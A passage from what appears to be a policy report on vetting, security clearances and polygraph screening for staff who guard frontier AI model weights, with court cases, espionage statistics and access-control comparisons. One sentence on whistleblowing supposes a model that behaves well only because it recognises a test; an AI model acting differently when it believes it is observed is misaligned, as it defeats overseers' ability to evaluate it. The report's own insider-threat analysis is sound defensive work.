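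Cleared employees would also have to report one another for heavy drinking, drug use, excessive debt, and apparent mental-health problems that might affect someone's ability to protect secrets, among other things. NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* treats reporting others as part of the process that keeps a clearance valid. Such reports can reveal changes that no database records, but the duty to make them can also lead people to hide their problems from friends. Sharif Mobley's coworkers at nuclear plants did not report his extremist remarks, even though their rules required it.

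### Secrecy and publication

Before seeing anything classified, an engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312. Its obligations continue after she leaves the project, the company and the industry. If she breaks it by disclosing classified information, the government can sue for any money she earns from the disclosure, and some disclosures are also crimes.

People with access to compartmented information also sign an agreement to submit relevant writing for government review before publication. The Supreme Court upheld a similar CIA agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), even though the government did not claim that the former officer's book contained classified information. The industrial security rules also require contractors to get government approval before publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract.

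If the engineer finds a new training method while adapting a model to classified intelligence reports, she may have to wait for a review before she can submit it to a conference or add the code to a public repository, even if the method works equally well on ordinary text. The wait could make her miss the conference's deadline. She may also need permission to describe a software bug she found on the classified project to the uncleared colleagues who wrote the program.

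These restrictions don't cover research unrelated to the government, so a cleared engineer can publish her commercial work as freely as her employer allows. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes changing that by treating the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets and requiring clearances for the staff. Arnold, who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, argues that transparency cannot stop Chinese espionage. But his plan would put much of a developer's core research under secrecy rules, including results that outside scientists might need to check the developer's safety claims.

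### Changing employers

Frontier AI researchers change companies often. When a cleared engineer leaves, her access to classified information ends. Another cleared company with a suitable contract can usually take over her clearance. If she joins a start-up with no classified work, she has no sponsor and stops filing travel reports, but she must still keep the secrets she learned.

This could hamper safety work. If she learned from a classified test that a certain attack defeats a common safeguard, she could not warn her new employer that its model has the same weakness. An agency would have to agree to share the finding with someone there who held a clearance and had a need to know.

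According to *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide for cleared companies, a company must still report adverse information about a cleared employee after her employment ends. The rule stops people from escaping scrutiny by resigning, but it also gives a resentful manager a way to harm a researcher who has left for a competitor.

### What the company must do

A cleared company must run an insider-threat program, train its cleared staff before they get access and every year afterward, inspect its own security, and submit to DCSA's reviews. eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* requires it to report events that could affect its own or an employee's eligibility, along with signs of an insider threat to classified information. The company must report actual or suspected espionage and sabotage to the FBI in writing, and must tell the agency that oversees its security about contacts that look like attempts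 to obtain secrets.

The duties are much weaker outside classified work. If a cleared engineer copied commercial model weights to a personal drive, the example developer would probably have to report her, because the theft would cast doubt on her trustworthiness. The industrial security rules would generally not require a report if an uncleared colleague did the same. The mandatory monitoring covers only classified systems, which do not include the company's training cluster.

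If a developer extended the program to everyone who handles weights, the most useful parts would probably be a single office that combines reports from security, personnel and computer logs, and a rule requiring staff to report strangers who ask about their work.

### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a naval base that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him because the job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures but could not decide whether Egan deserved the clearance.

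The Court reasoned that a clearance depends on a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, and that the executive branch is better placed to make that prediction. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* explains that later courts have asked whether they could resolve a claim without second-guessing it. In *Mowery* (2022), for example, the CIA stopped processing a man for an assignment after a psychological evaluation, and an appeals court dismissed his religious discrimination claim. The agency hadn't formally denied him a clearance, but the judges found that it had made the same kind of judgment.

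Courts can still hear some claims. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit allowed a discrimination claim to proceed if employees had knowingly made false reports to security officials. Courts disagree about whether constitutional challenges to a clearance decision itself can proceed.

Kelli-Ann Reilly's case shows how broadly the rule can apply. She had worked at the FBI for 26 years when she told her supervisor that the 2020 election "involved irregularities" and that courts might overturn it. Within a month, she says, the FBI suspended her clearance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026) reproduces the ruling in her lawsuit. The judge called her allegation of political screening "profoundly troubling" but dismissed the case in June 2026 because he had no jurisdiction. He had to assume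 her allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

### The revocations of 2025

In March 2025 the White House announced it was revoking the clearances of nearly 20 people, including former President Joe Biden and former Vice President Kamala Harris. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, posted on social media the names of 37 more people whose clearances were being revoked. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that the practice continued in August 2026, when the Pentagon accused Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, of telling a media outlet classified details about Air Force One. Kendall denied it and suggested the real reason was his criticism of the president. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, said the Pentagon never identified the information.

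Zaid had lost his own clearance in March 2025 and sued. A federal judge ruled for him that December, and he regained full access in January 2026. The government appealed.

The president also used clearances against companies. In an April 2025 memorandum, he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency and had rejected claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. The memorandum also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Krebs resigned from the company within days.

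Other orders suspended the clearances of lawyers at several large firms, threatened their government contracts and restricted their access to federal buildings. Four firms sued, and federal judges in Washington consistently ruled for them (Associated Press, *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them*, 2026). In the first ruling, Judge Beryl Howell distinguished the case from *Egan* because the government had suspended a whole firm's clearances without judging any individual lawyer. Suspensions would therefore be harder to challenge if the agency wrote separate reasons for each person.

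Nine other firms made deals with the White House instead, promising free legal services worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*. So a threat can win concessions even if a court would have blocked it.

In March 2026 the government moved to drop its appeals against the four firms, but then changed its mind. At the May hearing, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether courts could intervene if a Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer said they could not, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. He named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies. The appeals court apparently had not ruled by November 19, when *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson,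 2026) reported that the firms' lawyer could imagine the dispute reaching the Supreme Court.

### From a policy dispute to the training floor

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that the government will use security powers in a dispute with an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses," but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, the president and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

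The government's designation excluded Anthropic's products from military systems and contractors' defense work. It was not a clearance action, and the government did not base it on a finding about any employee's eligibility for access to classified information.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes.

- In California, the company won. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim." National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," which did not fit a supplier openly enforcing its contract. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert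 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis.
- In Washington, the company lost by two votes to one on September 25. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term and not over Anthropic's advocacy.

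Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in October, calling the Pentagon's process a "sham."

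On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision had become public by the end of November, so the designation under the second statute remained in force.

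Losing government business hurt Anthropic, but the company could still train and sell its models. A clearance requirement for staff who guard weights would give officials leverage over training and sales too. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, another guide for employers, notes that an agency can suspend a contractor's employee without a hearing, and that the employee can get one only when the agency moves to a final adverse decision. A suspended employee would lose access to the weights in the meantime.

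The government could leave a developer short of custodians by suspending only a few clearances. The example developer needs 54 custodians to keep two people in each of its six machine rooms around the clock. If it had 60 cleared custodians, suspending seven would leave it one short. Replacements without clearances would wait months to get them.

An agency could also revoke the eligibility of a chief executive who serves as the company's senior management official. That official must hold a clearance for the company to keep its facility clearance, so the revocation could endanger all the company's classified work. The company could appoint someone else, but the government would then in effect have barred the chief executive from running it.

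Officials might be able to revoke a clearance without inventing a reason. The top two groups include 160 noncitizens, and many colleagues have relatives abroad, so some cleared employee will have failed to file a required report or made a friend who worries an adjudicator.

### Cleared employees who report safety concerns

Clearances would also limit whom employees can tell if they think a model is dangerous. An engineer on a classified project can raise the problem with a cleared manager who needs to know about it, or with the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. If the concern involves an intelligence program, a 1998 law lets her report it to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. She may not give classified details to a journalist, or to her own company's safety team if its members have no clearance, so she could be unable to consult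 the people best able to judge whether she is right.

Several laws protect her if she uses the right channel:

- Defense contractors may not dismiss or demote staff for reporting violations of law related to a Pentagon contract, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. The report has to go to a listed recipient, such as Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager at the company. Separate rules cover most work for intelligence agencies.
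- Officials may not revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. The employee can appeal inside the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.
- California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who assess or manage a developer's most serious risks when they report certain catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities. It does not authorize them to disclose classified information, and a state cannot restore a federal clearance.

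These protections work better for someone reporting a clear violation than for someone raising a scientific concern. An engineer who suspects that a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test may have no broken rule to report. She might also struggle to show that the danger is "specific" before the model has harmed anyone.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. An agency can cite a late travel report or an undisclosed friendship to justify revoking a clearance, and under *Egan* a court will probably refuse to consider whether that was the real reason. An employee who knows this may keep quiet even if nobody threatens her. A developer could reduce the problem by having some of its safety staff cleared for every classified project, so that an engineer could consult an expert who didn't manage her.

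### Statutory criteria and independent appeals

Supporters of vetting can reply that Congress doesn't have to copy the clearance system's weaknesses. *Egan* left room for Congress to authorize outside review. A statute for AI developers could require fixed grounds and an independent appeal for both refusals and removals, and could forbid removing someone because of their employer's policy positions.

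The Anthropic rulings support this reply, because the company won under the statute that required an adversary and lost under the one that covered any person. It might have won under both if Congress had written the narrower definition into both laws. Courts can also enforce appeal rights against intelligence agencies. In July 2026, in a case about dismissals rather than clearances, an appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let fired officers appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*.

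Congress would have to provide for review explicitly. A court could apply *Egan* to a government decision about access to model weights, even though the weights are unclassified. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court extended the *Egan* rule to government employees in sensitive jobs, whether or not they saw classified information.

Delay is the harder problem. Anthropic waited almost six months for its victory in California, long enough for a developer to release two models. A suspended engineer might win her appeal only after her project had ended. A company facing a release deadline might give in long before it could win, as nine law firms did even without such a deadline.

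A statute could therefore let the engineer keep working under supervision during an appeal, but not let her copy weights by herself. If officials thought even this was too dangerous, they could order her immediate removal for perhaps two weeks, and an independent reviewer would have to approve any extension. The company could still suspend her on its own authority. Under these rules, the government could stop a suspected spy quickly but would find it harder to use a long suspension as pressure in a contract dispute.

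## Whether background investigations and polygraphs predict insider harm

A fair appeals process can protect an engineer from a mistaken decision, but it can't make vetting any better at identifying spies. That depends on predictive validity, which is how closely the results of vetting match what people later do. Agencies have little data with which to measure it:

- Spies are so rare that an agency can vet thousands of people without encountering one.
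- Spies who escape detection look like loyal employees in the records.
- Agencies turn away applicants they consider risky, so they never learn which of them would have done harm.
- People who stay honest, or never apply, because they fear getting caught leave no trace.

Undetected spies make vetting look better than it is, and deterred ones make it look worse. Nobody knows which error is larger.

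The polygraph is easier to study than a background investigation, because researchers can ask volunteers to lie and then check whether the examiner noticed.

### What the polygraph studies measured

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from these recordings whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used 57 studies to estimate how accurate these judgments are. All 57 tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes.

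The council measured polygraph accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median was 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 in seven sets from real investigations. When examiners wrongly failed about 10 percent of truthful people, they caught between 43 and 100 percent of liars, depending on the study.

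The National Research Council thought both medians probably overstated real accuracy. Laboratory volunteers lie about a clear, recent event under controlled conditions. In real investigations, examiners often know some of the evidence before they start, and researchers can include only cases where the truth later came out. A guilty suspect who passes the test and never confesses may not appear in the data.

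Screening employees is harder than investigating a crime because the questions are vague. If an examiner asks an engineer whether she has ever revealed protected information, she may think of a careless remark at a conference and not know whether it counts.

The few studies of polygraph screening are weak. In one simulation of the Energy Department's test for espionage and sabotage, examiners caught about 85 percent of liars and cleared about 78 percent of truthful people. But when truthful people failed, examiners could look for an innocent explanation and drop them from the results, which made false alarms look less common. In another simulation, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty. The only study of real screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, who were asked about convictions, bankruptcies and marijuana, not espionage.

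Several studies found that polygraph examiners could often tell that someone had lied but not which answer was the lie. An examiner might therefore question an engineer at length about her foreign friends even though her lie was about copying files.

Spies can also practice for polygraphs. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, describes how Cuban officers gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs in 1985. She then spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency until 2001 and passed a real polygraph during that time. Her case doesn't prove that the practice helped, since some untrained liars pass too.

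### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To illustrate the problem, the council imagined an agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports for screening. The agency can choose how suspicious a result must be for someone to fail.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
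|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the sensitive setting, the agency would have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the strict setting, it would accuse far fewer loyal employees but miss most of the spies. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), a plain-language account of the review, calls the polygraph "a blunt instrument" and notes that the example also assumes that no spy tries to beat the test.

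Researchers still disagree about how accurate the polygraph is. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar concluded in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) that the quality of research had changed little and that the council's findings still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler were more favorable in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (2021), which combined 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between the test results and the truth, where 1 would be perfect. They also found that accuracy rose with people's motivation, which weakens the argument that the test would fail when the stakes are high. Handler works for Converus, which sells lie-detection tests.

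This dispute mostly concerns polygraphs in criminal cases, where a large share of the people tested may be guilty. Honts and colleagues accept that foreign agents are likely to be very rare among people screened for national security jobs. If so, even a much better test would flag more loyal employees than foreign agents.

### Testing the example developer's top 400

Suppose a new law let the government give polygraphs to all 400 people in the example developer's top two groups, and exactly one of them is a spy. In the council's sensitive setting, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees fail. The expected results are:

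- True alarms: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8
- False alarms: 399 × 0.16 = about 64

Failing the test would raise someone's chance of being the spy about fivefold, from one in 400 to one in 81, but 80 of every 81 people who failed would be loyal.

The strict setting would reduce false alarms to fewer than two, and someone who failed would have an 11 percent chance of being the spy. But the spy would have an 80 percent chance of passing.

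A better test could still produce mostly false alarms. If examiners caught 90 percent of spies and wrongly failed only 10 percent of loyal staff, 40 loyal people would still fail, and only about one in 45 people who failed would be a spy. Examiners who caught 80 percent of spies would have to limit false alarms to one in 500 loyal employees for a failed test to indicate a 50 percent chance that someone was a spy.

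One spy among 400 is also a pessimistic assumption. It is two and a half times the rate in the council's example, and at the council's rate only one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. Nobody has measured the rate at AI developers, but it could be higher than in government because a few hundred people there control something that foreign states want badly.

If everyone who failed lost access, the company would have trouble running its machine rooms. About ten of its 60 weights custodians would fail despite being loyal, which would leave about 50. The company needs 54 to keep two people in each of its six rooms.

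### When a failed test only opens an inquiry

The council recommended that agencies using polygraph screening treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. This makes false alarms less harmful, but the quality of the investigation then matters a great deal.

Suppose investigators spend 40 hours on each person who fails, recognize a real spy half the time, and mistake a loyal employee for a spy once in 100 cases. These figures are assumptions, as is the idea that the two kinds of error are unrelated.

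| Approach | Hours of work | Chance of finding the spy | Loyal staff wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, then investigate those who fail | About 2,600 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Investigate all 400 without a polygraph | 16,000 | 50% | 4 |

There is a reasonable case for using the polygraph to decide whom to investigate first, because it saves more than four-fifths of the investigators' time and leads to fewer false accusations. But someone whom both the examiner and the investigators suspected would more likely be loyal than a spy.

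The weak point of polygraph screening is the second step, following up on people who fail. Doctors can use a crude screening test because they usually have a more accurate one for patients who test positive, but the council found no such test to follow the polygraph. An investigator can check bank records and travel, but an innocent engineer cannot prove that she never met a foreign intelligence officer. She might remain under suspicion for months, even without a formal accusation.

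Government rules already follow part of the council's advice. Under SEAD 4, adjudicators may not act against someone because an examiner judged her polygraph charts deceptive unless they also have other significant information. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) reviews the Energy Department's program after Congress told the department to take the council's findings into account. In 2006 the department ended routine screening for most of the staff it had covered, but kept polygraphs for some high-risk positions and for cases with a specific cause for concern.

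The CIA and the National Security Agency keep their polygraphs partly because people admit things during them. If an applicant confesses to taking secret files home, investigators can check her account whether or not the polygraph can detect lies. The council thought polygraphs probably helped somewhat to draw out admissions and deter spies. Both effects depend on people believing that the test is accurate, and the council warned that officials who share this belief may relax other precautions.

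A developer could not screen job applicants with polygraphs as the agencies do, because the law bars most private employers from doing so. The law has a limited exception for investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, when the company reasonably suspects an employee who had access. The scientific evidence for polygraphs is also strongest for this use.

### What 209 known spies show about clearances

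No comparable set of experiments exists for background investigations. The council listed them among possible alternatives to the polygraph but found that none had been shown to work better. The main evidence comes from looking back at people the government caught.

Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. When they began, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of nine was unknown. At least 12 of the 62 used information they remembered or documents they had kept from earlier access. In total, at least 150 of the 209, or roughly seven in ten, had authorized access to secrets at some point.

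This doesn't show that vetting is useless. People with clearances have the secrets that foreign governments want, so they would make up most spies even if vetting kept out many would-be spies. Also, only 37 people with clearances are known to have begun spying between 1990 and 2015, fewer than two a year among millions of clearance holders. Vetting may have helped keep that number low, but the data cannot show what would have happened without it.

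The proportion of offenders without a clearance rose from 18 percent of those who began before 1980 to 43 percent of those who began after 1989. Herbig attributes the increase partly to the variety of offenses involved, including illegal exports and work as an unregistered foreign agent. Many of these offenses don't require access to classified information, so the increase should not be credited to better vetting.

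#### Joining in order to spy

An investigation before hiring has the best chance of stopping someone who already works for a foreign government, as some of the 209 did. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers in the late 1970s and told him to look for a Washington job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance and spied for about 30 years.

Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver to apply to the CIA, but the government discovered the plan before he got the job. Cases like his are the best evidence for initial vetting, though officials haven't said publicly how they first learned of the plan.

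British data support Martin and Mercer's view that infiltration is the less common route. In a 2013 study of insider cases, the government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure classified only 6 percent as deliberate infiltration. The study also covered fraud and leaks, so the share of infiltrators among foreign spies could be higher. Infiltrators may also be harder to catch, since a foreign intelligence service can train them before they apply.

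#### Years without detection

Of the 209 offenders, the authorities stopped 54 before they passed on any information, while 56 spied for at least five years. For much of this period, the government reinvestigated Top Secret holders about every five years, so it probably reinvestigated many of the 56 at least once while they were spying.

The share of spies who lasted five years fell from 37 percent of those who began before 1980 to 18 percent of those who began after 1989. Herbig calls this "heartening," but the comparison makes recent counterintelligence look better than it was. Someone who began in 2005 and spied undetected for 20 years could not appear in data that ended in 2015.

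Many of these people would not have stood out in the records that investigators search. Among those who began after 1989, 68 percent received no payment, so checks for unexplained wealth would have missed them. Money was a motive for 28 percent, down from 45 percent in the 1980s, and 22 percent had divided loyalties. More than half were 40 or older when they began, so an investigation from the start of their careers could have been decades old by then.

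As with a failed polygraph, most people who show even a genuine warning sign are loyal. Suppose 40 percent of spies and 10 percent of loyal employees have serious money problems. Among the example developer's 400 staff, investigators would expect to flag about 40 loyal people and have a 40 percent chance of flagging the spy. An employee with serious money problems would have about a 1 percent chance of being the spy.

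### What continuous vetting can find

Continuous vetting reveals arrests and debts sooner than periodic reinvestigations did, but the GAO and the Performance Accountability Council report totals for alerts and follow-up investigations, not confirmed spies.

Spies probably account for a tiny proportion of follow-up investigations. Even if ten of the 27,000 open at the end of June 2026 concerned undetected spies, that would be one in every 2,700. The others might still be worthwhile, since a serious debt can make an employee easier to recruit and an arrest may show that she is unreliable. But a large number of alerts does not necessarily mean that the system is catching spies.

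The checks also catch an event only if it leaves a record in a database that the government searches, and a secret job offer from a foreign start-up usually doesn't leave one.

### Three insiders and the controls that might have stopped them

#### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026, joined the company in 2019. According to prosecutors, he began copying files in May 2022, and a Beijing start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer the next month. He founded his own company in China within a year.

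An investigation in 2019 could not have found business ties that did not yet exist. A yearly questionnaire would have helped only if he had answered honestly. His travel records might have prompted questions, because he spent several months in China from late 2022 while helping the start-up raise money.

Google had better chances to catch Ding through its own systems. He copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google detected some later uploads in December 2023, but he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google cut off his access only after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It then found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

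#### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He betrayed many of the agency's Soviet sources, at least ten of whom were executed. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991.

Ames did show a classic warning sign when he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary. The CIA began investigating his finances in 1989 but assigned the investigator to other work, and the FBI did not arrest Ames until 1994. Automated financial checks might have alerted the CIA sooner, but it already had enough information to justify a thorough inquiry.

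#### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts and held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information. He posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

His case supports more cautious initial vetting more strongly than the other two do. He got his clearance even though his school had suspended him over remarks about weapons and violence and local police had refused him a firearms permit. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit did not know about concerns raised during the clearance process.

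Supervisors in his unit also caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and told him to stop, but did not fully report what they had seen. He sometimes worked night shifts with little supervision, and nobody monitored what staff printed.

| Control | Ding | Ames | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vetting | Little effect, because the known ties came later | Little effect, because he had joined decades earlier | Could have kept him out |
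| Monitoring | Could have exposed the uploads earlier | Could have exposed his wealth years earlier | Could have stopped him months earlier |
| Tighter access | Could have limited how much he took | Could have exposed fewer sources | Could have prevented most of the leak |

The clues look more obvious now than they did at the time. Many teenagers make violent remarks and never leak a document, and many engineers upload files to personal accounts out of carelessness. Because all three insiders were caught, these cases may also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Still, in each case someone at the employer noticed suspicious behavior before the arrest and could have followed it up more thoroughly.

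### Vetting compared with limits on access

The example developer can change who is able to copy its weights, so it can compare the effects of this change and a polygraph. Suppose all 400 people in the top two groups can copy the weights, and the one spy is equally likely to be any of them.

| Measure | Chance that the spy can still copy the weights | Loyal staff who lose access because of a failed test |
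|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 0 |
| Test all 400 and remove those who fail | 20% | About 64 |
| Limit access to 60 people | 15% | 0 |
| Limit access to 60, then test them | 3% | About 10 |

Limiting access reduces insider risk slightly more than the polygraph does, without accusing anyone. The other 340 people lose access they don't need for their work, which harms them much less than being suspected of espionage.

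This comparison overstates the benefit of access limits if the spy can choose a job. A foreign service would try to recruit one of the 60 people with access, or tell its agent to apply for a transfer into that group. If the spy were certain to be in the group, restricting access to its members would not reduce the risk, and the company would have to rely on vetting, monitoring and the two-person rule.

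A two-person rule would stop a spy who worked alone, provided the second person paid attention. It would be less effective against two spies working together. The 60 custodians can form 1,770 pairs. With six rooms and three shifts a day, the company would fill 126 two-person shifts a week. If it assigned people at random, two spies would share a shift about once every 14 weeks. The company could reduce this danger by requiring a third person outside the room to approve any large data transfer.

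The National Security Agency announced a two-person rule for system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, copied a huge number of its documents in 2013. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had still not applied its new controls consistently.

Logging produces false alarms too, because honest engineers move large files every day. But an analyst who receives an alert can check which file moved, where it went and whether a manager approved it. The council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. Physical searches also produce evidence that can be checked, such as the recorder OpenAI's staff found in the Alfozan case.

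None of these controls does much to stop people from leaving with information they remember. Myers often memorized documents at the State Department and wrote down their contents at home. Researchers can remember a training method too, so to protect it a developer has to rely more on judging their trustworthiness, the task for which the evidence is weakest.

### Evidence that researchers could collect

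Better data on vetting would take a long time to collect, even if every developer cooperated. Suppose one in every 1,000 unvetted staff did serious harm each year, and vetting halved that rate. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need about 47,000 years of employment among vetted staff and the same among unvetted staff. Ten developers with 100 vetted staff each would take 47 years to accumulate the vetted total. Researchers would also have to assume that the companies eventually caught every harmful insider.

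Agencies already approve some people with a warning or conditions, or after an appeal. They could compare these people with colleagues approved without hesitation. If the first group were no more likely to commit security violations, the criteria might be stricter than necessary. Violations are much more common than espionage, so this comparison would need fewer people and could give results sooner than a study of espionage, but someone who forgets to lock a safe is not necessarily more likely to become a spy.

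Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers include records of security violations and statistics on insider risk in confidential reports to regulators. If developers used the same definitions, regulators could compare companies with deep vetting to those without it. They would have to account for differences in monitoring, since a company with better monitoring will probably record more violations.

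Technical controls are much easier to test than background investigations. A developer can ask a trusted employee to try to copy a dummy set of weights, persuade a colleague to skip the two-person rule, or send files to a personal account. It can repeat this every month and count how often someone stops the attempt. Agencies could send applicants with invented histories through a background investigation, but that would show only whether investigators notice false information, not whether they can recognize an honest applicant who will turn against her employer five years later.
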